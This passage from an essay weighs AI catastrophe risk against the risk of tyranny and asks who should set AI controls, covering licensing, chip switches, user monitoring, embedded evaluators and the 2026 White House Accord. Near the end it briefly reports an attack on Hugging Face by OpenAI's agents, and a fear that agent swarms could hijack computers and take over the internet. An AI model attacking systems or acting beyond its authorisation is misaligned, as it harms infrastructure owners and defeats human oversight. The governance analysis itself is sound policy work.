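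AI could produce the same combination. Suppose a government builds the world's most capable model in secret and allows no outside inspection. Its citizens can't check the power this gives their rulers. If the model also has a flaw that could let it escape human control, fewer people can notice it.

Other measures reduce both dangers. One is whistleblower protection, which Harris proposes and Bostrom includes among his modest first steps. Bostrom's list also includes better air filters, a defensive technology that protects everyone in a room without recording what they do.

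The line would be accurate for a society that had already taken every step of this kind, since it could then become safer only by giving up liberty. Some choices may be like that now, such as whether to publish the weights of a model with dangerous biological capabilities. But a government that treats every choice this way will overlook measures that improve safety with little or no loss of liberty.

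### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a better picture in their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They plot the power of the state against the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise, protest and constrain their rulers. A state far stronger than society suppresses freedom, and they call it a despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. They call a state too weak to keep order or protect rights an absent Leviathan. Liberty survives in the narrow corridor between the two, where state and society are each strong enough to check the other.

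On this plane the corridor widens as both powers grow, which helps a country stay inside when one side gains power. Suppose, as a made-up rule, that a country stays in the corridor as long as neither power is more than one and a half times the other. If both powers are at 10 and a new surveillance tool adds 10 to the state's, the state becomes twice as strong as society and the country leaves the corridor. If both are at 100, the same tool makes the state only 10% stronger than society, and the country stays inside. The extra room helps less if a technology multiplies power. A tool that doubles the state's power pushes both countries out. For AI, the important question is therefore whether society's power can grow as fast as the state's.

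Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks, and they think it could push countries toward either side of the corridor. A government could use it to analyse vast streams of data in real time and predict what individuals will do, which would move the country toward the despotic Leviathan. If the same abilities spread widely instead, organisations that coordinate thousands of AI agents might outcompete traditional institutions and weaken the state's authority, moving the country toward the absent Leviathan.

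Bullock and colleagues give several reasons why the corridor is narrow. State and society both keep trying to expand their power. The right balance depends on a country's history and culture, so one country can't simply copy another's institutions. New technology also shifts the balance. They cite researchers who argue that industrialisation helped democracy because manufacturing jobs made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. By the same reasoning, an economy in which AI did most of the work could weaken society, because strikes would put little pressure on rulers who didn't need the strikers.

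They examine these risks at three levels of government:

- At the micro level, AI takes over individual decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, such as whether to grant a permit. This may make the decisions faster and more consistent, but it also removes people who could refuse an unlawful order.
- At the meso level, the structure of public bodies changes as connected systems take over work that separate offices used to do. Technology alone doesn't make a state capable. Bullock and colleagues describe a fraud-detection model that correctly identified sham firms, while the tax department responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.
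- At the macro level, AI changes how citizens influence their rulers. It could give representatives a much fuller account of what voters want, but it could also help someone manipulate the voters.

A country's government can drift toward weakness in one area and overreach in another. Its tax office may be unable to act on good information while its police track every protester. Averaging the two would make the country look balanced, even though its citizens suffer from both problems.

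The corridor is mainly a theory of liberty, and a country in the middle of it could still suffer an engineered pandemic. Today's free countries are all in Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition. But the theory suggests that escaping his dilemma would require a state strong enough to stop nearly every attacker and a society strong enough to remove the people who run that state. Surveillance makes this combination difficult, because the state could use the same tag to find bomb-makers and strike organisers. It is also hard to tell whether a country has both kinds of power, since neither has an agreed measure.

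### What it takes to walk the path forever

Suppose a country, or the whole world, finds a safe position and then has to keep to it forever, as Suleyman says. Cutting the yearly chance of a fatal misstep from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the chance of surviving a century from 37 per cent to 90 per cent, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is still only 37 per cent. Making a constant risk ten times smaller delays the likely disaster about tenfold, but it remains just as certain eventually.

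Now suppose the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade. The chance of getting through the first decade is about 90 per cent, through the second 95 per cent, and through the third nearly 98 per cent. The yearly risks add up to 10 percentage points in the first decade, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third, and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 points. The chance of survival therefore levels off at about 82 per cent.

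| Yearly chance of a fatal misstep | Still on the path after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1%, halving every decade, plus a constant 0.2% | 67% | 30% | 11% |

The last row represents a world that steadily gets better at preventing catastrophe, but whose controls leave a constant 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a tyranny that nobody can end. That constant risk eventually cancels the progress against catastrophe. Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent over a thousand years works out at about one chance in 20,000 each year if the risk is spread evenly. The 0.2 per cent is roughly forty times higher, so it describes a world in which the controls have made permanent tyranny much easier to establish.

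These numbers are only illustrations, and the best choice depends on how far ahead people look. A constant 0.1 per cent risk gives better odds than the halving risk for the first 200 years, so someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could reasonably prefer it. But anyone who takes "forever" literally needs the risk to keep falling quickly enough, not just stay low.

Nothing guarantees that the risk of catastrophe will fall. Huemer (2020) argues that the more good a technology can do, the more harm it can usually do, so ordinary progress may keep raising the stakes. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when people develop an affordable protection against it. A policy for the narrow path would have to bring such protections into use faster than new dangers appear. It would also have to make permanent tyranny less likely over time.

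## How should the two kinds of mistake be weighed when choosing a control?

Measures that lower the risk of an AI catastrophe often raise the risk of dystopia. Licences, monitoring and chip controls can all stop an attacker or a reckless developer, but they also give somebody power that a later government could misuse. A legislature can therefore make the mistake of rejecting a control that would have prevented a catastrophe, or of adopting one that later helps a tyrant.

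### Why caution alone can't decide

The natural advice is to play safe, which environmental law formalizes as the precautionary principle. The principle comes in different strengths. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and called for anyone who proposes a risky activity to bear the burden of proof. By that standard, an AI company would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

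The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the precautionary principle incoherent in *Laws of Fear* (2005), a case he had already made at length in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He objects that the strong version leads to no decision at all, rather than to bad ones. Regulation creates risks and so does the lack of it, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to refuse every option, including doing nothing.

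AI controls fit his argument unusually well. Suppose a government proposes a law requiring AI companies to report suspicious users to the police. People who fear an engineered pandemic can correctly use the principle to demand the law, since nobody has shown that unmonitored models are safe, and people who fear a police state can just as correctly use it to demand that the government drop the law, since nobody has shown that such reporting is safe.

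Sunstein thinks many people find the precautionary principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, dwell on dangers that come easily to mind, pay too little attention to how likely those dangers are, and overlook the side effects of regulation. The danger they picture will depend on whether they have just read Bostrom on the pathogen or Caplan on the secret police.

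*Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, from the American advocacy group the Center for Progressive Reform, offers a partial defense of precaution: the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. A country that saves energy instead of drilling for oil at sea avoids a possible disaster and runs no appreciable risk in return. That is true, and better air filters are a similar case in this debate. But the defense is only partial because nobody needs a principle to choose air filters, and the disputed controls have terrible risks on both sides.

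The weaker Rio version avoids the paralysis but offers little guidance. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) cites critics who find weak versions trivial, since no one claims that governments must be certain before they act. The Rio version also applies equally to both dangers, because it rejects uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring either pathogens or tyranny.

### Weighing the two losses

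If a government can't choose by caution alone, it has to compare how much a control reduces one danger with how much it increases the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a certain control the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1.0 per cent and the yearly chance of lasting authoritarian rule is 0.2 per cent. The control lowers the chance of catastrophe to 0.4 per cent and raises the chance of authoritarian rule to 0.5 per cent.

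Write C for how bad the catastrophe would be and A for how bad the authoritarian rule would be. The expected loss is each chance multiplied by its loss:

- without the control, 0.010 × C + 0.002 × A
- with the control, 0.004 × C + 0.005 × A

The control lowers the expected yearly harm from catastrophe by 0.006 × C and raises the expected yearly harm from lasting tyranny by 0.003 × A, so it is worth having only if A is less than twice C. People who consider the two outcomes equally bad should accept the control, because it cuts the combined yearly chance of disaster from 1.2 to 0.9 per cent. People who consider lasting tyranny three times as bad as the catastrophe should reject it.

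Suppose the control works less well than its supporters hope and cuts the chance of catastrophe by only 0.2 points, from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent. It saves 0.002 × C, so it is worth having only if A is less than two thirds of C. People who think the two outcomes equally bad should now vote against it, although their values haven't changed. The size of the side effect matters just as much. The table gives the highest ratio of A to C at which the control is still worth having.

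| | Raises the chance of tyranny by 0.1 points | Raises it by 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 points | 6 | 2 |
| Cuts it by 0.2 points | 2 | 2/3 |

People who disagree about whether a control is "too authoritarian" may therefore disagree about how well it works, how easily somebody could abuse it, or how bad the two outcomes are. Each question needs different evidence. Testers can attack a safeguard and see how often it fails. Historians can study what governments did with similar powers, though few past cases closely resemble AI. No experiment can show how bad tyranny is compared with mass death.

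That last comparison also depends on what people mean by catastrophe. Civilisation might recover within a few generations from a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold, but people could never end the authoritarian rule. A reasonable person could therefore put A well above twice C. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the same person might put A far below C, because people living under a tyranny at least have descendants who may outlive it. Two legislators could agree on every probability and still vote differently because one was thinking of a pandemic and the other of extinction.

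The calculation ignores the control's ordinary drawbacks, such as slower medical research when a model is restricted, and it treats the chances as known. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives runaway AI as an example of a disaster whose likelihood is difficult or impossible to quantify, because nothing like it has happened. He warns that leaving such disasters out of an analysis may seriously skew the result. Including an invented 1.0 per cent avoids that mistake, but readers may take the guess for a measurement.

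Sometimes rough ranges are enough. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes break-even analysis, in which regulators check whether their decision would change anywhere within the range they consider possible. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it without knowing more. In the table, the limit runs from two thirds to 6. If everyone in a parliament puts A at less than half of C, they can all accept the control and stop arguing about its exact effects. If they all put A at more than 7 times C, they can all reject it. In practice many of them will fall in between, and the calculation will only show where they disagree.

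### Choosing without reliable probabilities

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can name the possible outcomes but not their odds. Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, but he doubts anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10 per cent or 60.

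One rule for such cases is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, considers it a terrible idea for most regulation, but attractive under certain conditions. In a later paper, he says the rule is most reasonable when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's and little is lost by avoiding it. Neither condition holds here. In the invented example, catastrophe and tyranny both remain possible with or without the control, so the worst outcome is the same either way and maximin doesn't favor either option.

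Minimax regret is more useful. A decision-maker lists several ways the world might be and works out, for each, how much worse every option would do than the best option for that world. That gap is the option's regret, and she picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a government must choose among no monitoring of AI users, strict monitoring, and limited monitoring of only requests about dangerous biology. In one possible world, attackers are ready to exploit AI. In another, there are no such attackers, but a future ruler will abuse whatever monitoring exists. The losses are again made up.

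| | Loss if attackers are ready | Loss if a ruler will abuse the system | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Limited monitoring | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Strict monitoring | 10 | 80 | 80 |

In the world with attackers, strict monitoring has the smallest loss, 10, so having no monitoring has a regret of 90. In the world with the abusive ruler, having no monitoring has the smallest loss, and strict monitoring has a regret of 80. Limited monitoring never has a regret above 30, so the government should choose it.

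That result supports a middle course only if the limited version prevents much of the loss. If it barely hindered attackers and the loss with it were 95, its largest regret would be 85, and strict monitoring would be the choice by a narrow margin. Bostrom's pathogen would be such a case, because a single missed attacker could release it. Minimax regret also requires figures for the losses and a list of possible worlds, and officials can choose both to get the answer they want.

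Another approach is to favour reversible decisions. Sunstein (2008) explains this in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* with an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which an authority must decide whether to log a virgin redwood forest. If it waits and learns that the timber is worth more than the wilderness, it can still cut the trees, but if it cuts them now and learns the opposite, it can't put them back. Waiting therefore has an extra value, called option value, provided the authority expects to learn something.

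Publishing a model's weights, like felling the forest, cannot be undone. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the model is dangerous and that publishing it brings a loss of 50. If the model is safe, publishing it brings a benefit of 10 today or 9 in a year. Publishing today is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 on average. If a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer would publish only a safe model, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. If testing would reveal nothing, waiting and then publishing is worth only 3.1. The case for delay therefore depends on what the developer or regulator will do with the time.

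Sunstein warns that there may be irreversible losses on all sides, which many supporters of this approach forget. His example is climate policy, where cutting emissions requires irrecoverable spending on equipment and may mean relying more on nuclear power. With AI, a government that waits to regulate may find that the weights are already public, while one that acts early may create a monitoring agency that is hard to close once it has a budget, a database and allies in parliament. Option value favours controls that are easy to switch off, which is a reason to prefer a temporary delay in releasing a model to a permanent register of its users.

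A plan can also be a series of steps prepared in advance. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, developed this method for Dutch water managers, who face a real version of the river authority's problem. Planners define success and list the actions that could achieve it. For each action, they estimate a tipping point, when it will no longer be good enough. They then map the routes from one action to the next and choose a few they prefer. They start only the first actions immediately, and decide which signs to watch and what will trigger a change of course.

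Haasnoot and colleagues tested this on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water. Success meant no floods for 100 years and a water shortage no more than about once a decade. They estimated that the current plan would last about 30 years and that improvements could add ten. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea, which would require higher dikes but would let the lake still drain by gravity and store more water for droughts. Or they could keep the lake at its present level with huge pumps, but this would rule out raising the level to store more water. Planning only for floods would therefore limit what they could later do about drought.

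An AI regulator could apply the same reasoning by starting with a register of large data centres, preparing compulsory tests without yet requiring them, and avoiding early steps that make later ones impossible to refuse. For instance, connecting every AI company's user records to a police database would make a future government surveillance programme much easier.

But the method suits slow changes with clear measurements. Haasnoot and colleagues say the timing of a tipping point need only be roughly right, such as within 40 to 60 years. A 20-year margin would be useless for AI, where a frontier model becomes ordinary in three years. The Dutch also have a clear idea of what counts as a flood. And unlike a lake, a new agency may well resist the next change of course. Haasnoot and colleagues describe their case as a simplified illustration, so it doesn't prove that the method works even for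 water.

### Four controls and the proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a more familiar method, the proportionality test, to decide whether a government may restrict people's rights. They first check that the government has a legitimate aim. Then they consider suitability (whether the measure advances the aim), necessity (whether a less intrusive measure would work about as well) and finally balance (whether the benefit justifies the harm to the people affected). A measure that fails at any stage is unlawful. Because balance comes last, judges can reject a useless or needlessly harsh measure without deciding how bad tyranny is.

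Preventing a catastrophe is clearly a legitimate aim, so the dispute is over the other three stages. The controls in this debate differ most in how many people they affect.

| Control | Whom it touches | Danger it reduces | Abuse it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of chips and data centres | Chip makers, cloud companies and large developers | Reckless or secret training of frontier models | Whoever controls the chips can cut off rivals |
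| Licensing of frontier developers | A few companies directly, and their customers indirectly | Release of models with dangerous abilities | Officials can punish critics, and licensed companies can keep out competitors |
| Identity checks and monitoring of AI users | Everyone who uses a hosted model | Misuse of models that companies run on their own servers | Companies and police can learn what people ask and exclude those they dislike |
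| Surveillance of whole populations | Everybody | Attacks by individuals and small groups, with or without AI | Rulers can find and crush opponents before they organise |

Controls on chips are the least intrusive place to start. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes one design in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI chips would contain a component that lets them run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign an approval each week. In an emergency, any one of the bodies could withhold its signature, with the aim of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to give people time to prepare. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

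The signatures would cover every chip at once, so nobody could switch off a rival's data centre and leave their own running. But any one of the three bodies could still threaten to stop all the chips. If each had a 1 per cent chance a year of refusing to sign for a bad reason, independently of the others, the chance of a wrongful stoppage would be about 3 per cent a year. Requiring only two signatures would cut that to 0.03 per cent, but it would make the opposite mistake more likely, because two bodies could keep the chips running when the third had good reason to stop them.

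Chip controls would be suitable against a dangerous training run, since such a run needs many chips, but they would do little about a model that people have already downloaded. Buterin also expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop about five years later. Chip controls are therefore suitable for some dangers and for a limited time.

Licensing also touches few people, but officials decide case by case, so they have more room for favouritism. Necessity is the hardest stage for licensing to pass, because legislators could rely on liability instead. Buterin prefers liability as the first resort, and would extend it to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks to give them a reason to secure it. Liability suits fraud much better than an engineered pandemic, so a licence looks excessive for preventing fraud but could pass that stage for preventing a pandemic. Buterin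 also points out that governments would probably exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and a licensing law with that exemption would be much less suitable than it looks.

A law that defines frontier developers by spending or computing power may miss the next dangerous model. SB 1047, a California bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. Buterin notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon reported training a very capable model for about $6 million.

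Monitoring users is a much bigger step, because nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose a billion people use AI services and 1,000 of them are dangerous. Even a detector that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others would flag 990 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right.

If an investigator spends an hour on each flag, the work takes a million hours, enough to occupy more than 500 people full time for a year. If the police act on the flags without investigating them, they will harass about a thousand innocent people for each dangerous one they stop. For half of the flags to be right, the company would have to cut false alarms a thousandfold, to about one per million harmless users.

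There are easier ways to improve the result. If the company added a second detector, just as accurate and independent of the first, both would flag about 980 dangerous users and 1,000 harmless ones. But detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Both may flag a novelist who asks how a poisoner would escape notice. The company could also check only the group of users where the danger is concentrated. If all 1,000 dangerous users are among a million people who ask for advanced help with biology, a single detector flags 990 dangerous users and 999 harmless ones, and the other 999 million users aren't monitored.

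Identity checks for a narrow set of dangerous functions may pass a test of necessity, and so may a system in which a flag leads only to a refusal or a second look. General monitoring with reports to the police should fail that test while the narrower controls are available. None of these controls helps much against someone with an open-weight model, who has no account to check. For that danger, checks on people who order synthetic DNA would affect far fewer people than monitoring everybody's conversations, and might do more good.

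The numbers are worse for surveillance of whole populations, as with Bostrom's freedom tag. With the same detector, the authorities would wrongly flag eight million people and still miss eight of the 800 attackers in the earlier example. The system isn't even suitable if one attacker is enough to cause the catastrophe, and it may not be necessary if it takes hundreds, because narrower measures might then work too. A government could justify it only if the danger were real, the detection nearly perfect and every lesser measure inadequate. Even then, the judges would reach the balancing stage and still have to compare A with C.

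The proportionality test therefore narrows the choice of control, but judges depend on the government for much of the evidence about secret dangers. They also usually review one measure at a time, although a chip register, a licence and an identity check may together give a government more power than any judge meant to allow.

### Measures that might reduce both dangers

Buterin hopes to avoid much of this weighing. His approach, d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), would speed up protective technologies more than offensive ones. He also wants the protective ones to work without making anyone more powerful. He argues that free societies flourish when defence is easy, but that when attack is easy, people will suffer a catastrophe or accept a protector who never steps down. Bostrom's urn suggests much the same choice, but Buterin wants to change the technology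 so that neither outcome is likely.

He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already have good ventilation and filters. Pocket testers detect the new virus in the air, and any modern hospital can make the vaccine from open instructions within weeks. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected, and the outbreak dies away in two months.

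Partial measures can be enough to stop an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and filters halve that to two. If 60 per cent of people then avoid passing the virus on, the average falls to 0.8, and an outbreak shrinks whenever the average is below one. Nobody has to find the attacker or obey an order. Where defences limit the damage from each attack, a society can avoid catastrophe without Bostrom's near-perfect policing.

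According to 80,000 Hours, Matt Clifford, who helped lead the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, called the idea one of the most important in the world. Entrepreneur First, the investment firm he co-founded, started a programme for companies that build such defences.

AI safety researchers made the criticism that Buterin found most compelling. They told him that the world could build his proposed defences if very powerful AI were 50 years away, but that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, society must also slow down the dangerous work. He largely accepts this. He proposes liability and the chip switch in case time is short, but admits that both have holes and are only stopgaps. His plan therefore still needs a control that someone could abuse, at least until the defences are ready.

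Defence may not be enough for other reasons too. Nuclear missiles have existed for most of a century, and no country has a reliable defence against a large attack. Some tools, such as an AI that finds flaws in software, help whichever side uses them first. Defenders must persuade millions of building owners and hospitals to install protection, and an attacker can target any that haven't. Air filters also wouldn't stop a superintelligent system from persuading people to hand over control, though Buterin hopes that better tools for judging information would help.

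Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They point out that controlling the models themselves gets harder as more developers appear, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. Societies can instead adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, that might mean keeping vital machines off the internet, fixing software flaws quickly, and keeping backups so that doctors can work again the next morning.

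Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, not a replacement. That seems right, because remedies only work if a disaster leaves people able to carry them out. Adaptation can also reduce liberty. A government could adapt to AI-written propaganda by teaching people to check sources, but it could also adapt by requiring every citizen to post under a verified name, which people worried about dystopia would dislike.

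Cryptography may make some controls less dangerous. A zero-knowledge proof lets a person convince a computer that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A biologist could prove that she holds a valid laboratory permit without giving her name, and an AI company could unlock a restricted function without keeping a list of who asked for it. Buterin reports that some government identity schemes already use such proofs. He also imagines a health system that uses them to collect infection data from thousands of devices while protecting the people who carry the devices.

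This could lower the chance of abuse while keeping most of the safety benefit, and in the expected-loss example it would move a control from the right-hand column of the table to the left. But the proof shows only that someone issued a permit, not that they gave it to the right person. An attacker who holds a permit is also harder to trace unless an official can uncover the name, in which case citizens must trust that official. A government could still refuse permits to biologists who criticise it, even if the mathematics hides their identities from the company.

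## Who decides where the line falls?

Someone has to decide how dangerous a model must be before a control applies to it, and how far that control may go. The decision depends partly on how bad they think tyranny would be compared with catastrophe, so people who agree on the facts can still draw the line in different places.

A good decision-maker has information about what the models can do, enough speed to act on it, and no conflict of interest. The people who live with the decision should have a reason to accept the decision-maker's right to make it (legitimacy) and a way to remove a decision-maker who abuses that right (removability). This table roughly rates the usual candidates.

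| Candidate | Information | Speed | Conflict of interest | Legitimacy | Removability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Best | Hours | Severe, since they profit from releases | Weak | Owners and boards can remove them, the public can't |
| National executive | Good if companies must report | Days | Wants AI for its own power and to beat rival states | Good if elected | At the next fair election |
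| Legislature | Second-hand | Years | Donors and local employers | Strong | At the next fair election |
| Courts | Whatever the parties bring | Months or years | Small | Indirect | Difficult, on purpose |
| Specialist regulator | Good if it can inspect | Weeks or months | May grow too close to the industry | Borrowed from the legislature | Government or legislature can replace its heads |
| International body | Whatever states let it see | Slow | Rivalry among its members | Weak | Very difficult |
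| The public | Poor at first, better in an assembly | Months or years | Small for most people | Strongest | Voters can only change their minds |

Developers know the models best because they build them, but for the same reason they profit from releasing them, which makes it awkward to let them decide where the line falls.

### What the White House Accord leaves to the companies

In the United States, developers still decide for themselves which abilities are too dangerous and when to pause. A recent agreement with the government leaves this largely unchanged. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" here simply means AI, because Trump told federal agencies the same day to use the new term.)

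The Accord is one page long and sets out four layers of oversight, according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking that nobody asked for. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks again, and a board committee receives the reports. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

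The auditor must determine whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But the company decides what is intended. If it chooses a lax limit on help with dangerous chemistry and its filter enforces that limit perfectly, the controls are operating as intended and an honest auditor would have to pass them.

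The Accord also has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from a rule that required them. Her question is still a good one, because a company allowed to choose its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

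The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Competitors who agree to release products more slowly usually harm their customers. A judge will find it hard to tell a safety measure from a cartel unless someone outside the companies has decided how fast they can develop AI.

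In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Microsoft and Inflection, which Suleyman then ran. The White House listed the commitments in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Three years later the Accord, which Microsoft hasn't signed, is still voluntary. On legislation, it says only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

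### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Earlier in September, Amodei (2026) had proposed a stricter outside check in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. He writes that AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed how badly a swarm of agents can behave. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

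Amodei proposes three steps, none of which is to stop training. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help judge whether its models are aligned. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI development, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

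The case for evaluators working inside a company is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such late testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company runs a model, such as whether its monitors cover every copy in use, and outsiders can't learn that by questioning the model. Apollo Research hopes to do this work itself, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

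Anthropic committed to the first step and in October admitted six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

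That is much better than an auditor who reads what the company chooses to send. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doesn't think six people can audit a frontier laboratory. He says that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

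The other difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the sensible condition that evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it for money. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a report even if no one pays them.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Nobody could enforce Altman's promise, a common problem with voluntary commitments.

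The evaluators' main power is to publish. A damning report might embarrass a company into holding back a model, but the company would still make the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on what developers do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, control the pace of frontier development, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The companies would still choose the most important number, the speed limit, unless the legislature set it instead of leaving it to industry standards.

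### When a builder defines containment

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the head of an AI company should not be designing any of this. He observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei expects pacing to give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a promise that every company will keep its position benefits the leading company most.

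The conflict can arise even when everyone is honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would earn the developer $10 billion, bring its customers another $20 billion in benefits, and carry some chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The developer can lose no more than the company is worth, say $500 billion. If it thinks only of its owners, it should release the model whenever the chance of disaster is below 2 per cent, because 2 per cent of $500 billion is $10 billion. For society as a whole, the chance must be below 0.6 per cent, because 0.6 per cent of $5 trillion is $30 billion, the total benefit. If the risk were 1 per cent, an honest and well-informed developer acting for its owners would release a model that everyone else should want it to hold back.

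Suleyman's position at Microsoft raises the same problem. In November 2025 he announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people and stays within limits. Days earlier, a new agreement with OpenAI had given Microsoft a stake of about 27 per cent in the company and left Microsoft free to pursue artificial general intelligence on its own. Microsoft therefore owns part of a leading developer and competes with it, while also renting out the data centres that developers need.

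Whoever defines containment for such a company is also deciding what it may sell:

- If containment means that a powerful model must stay under its maker's control, Microsoft can build superintelligence and call it contained.
- If it means that nobody may build superintelligence until outsiders can verify that it is safe, as ControlAI wants, Suleyman's own team would have to stop.
- If it means keeping weights private to prevent proliferation, companies that sell access to hosted models lose some of their cheapest competitors.
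- If it includes preventing a private monopoly, as Harris's version of the narrow path does, a government might want to break up the business.

Suleyman may sincerely prefer the first definition, since he called for containment before he joined Microsoft. But under his rule against building systems that can't be aligned, Microsoft would be the first to judge whether its own system meets that rule, after spending a great deal of money on it.

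The usual reply is that insiders know things outsiders don't. This is true, and a lawmaker who has never trained a model may pick a limit that engineers can easily avoid, or ban something harmless. But the same knowledge gives companies a head start in writing the law. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, and Altman met congressional leaders the same week, as Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

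Insiders' knowledge is a good reason to hear from them, but a much weaker reason to let them decide. Outsiders can get that knowledge through compulsory reports, embedded evaluators or the hiring of former staff, while the financial interest stays with the insiders. Aircraft makers also know more about their planes than inspectors do, but inspectors can still ground the planes, and most passengers are glad of that.

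### What governments can do now

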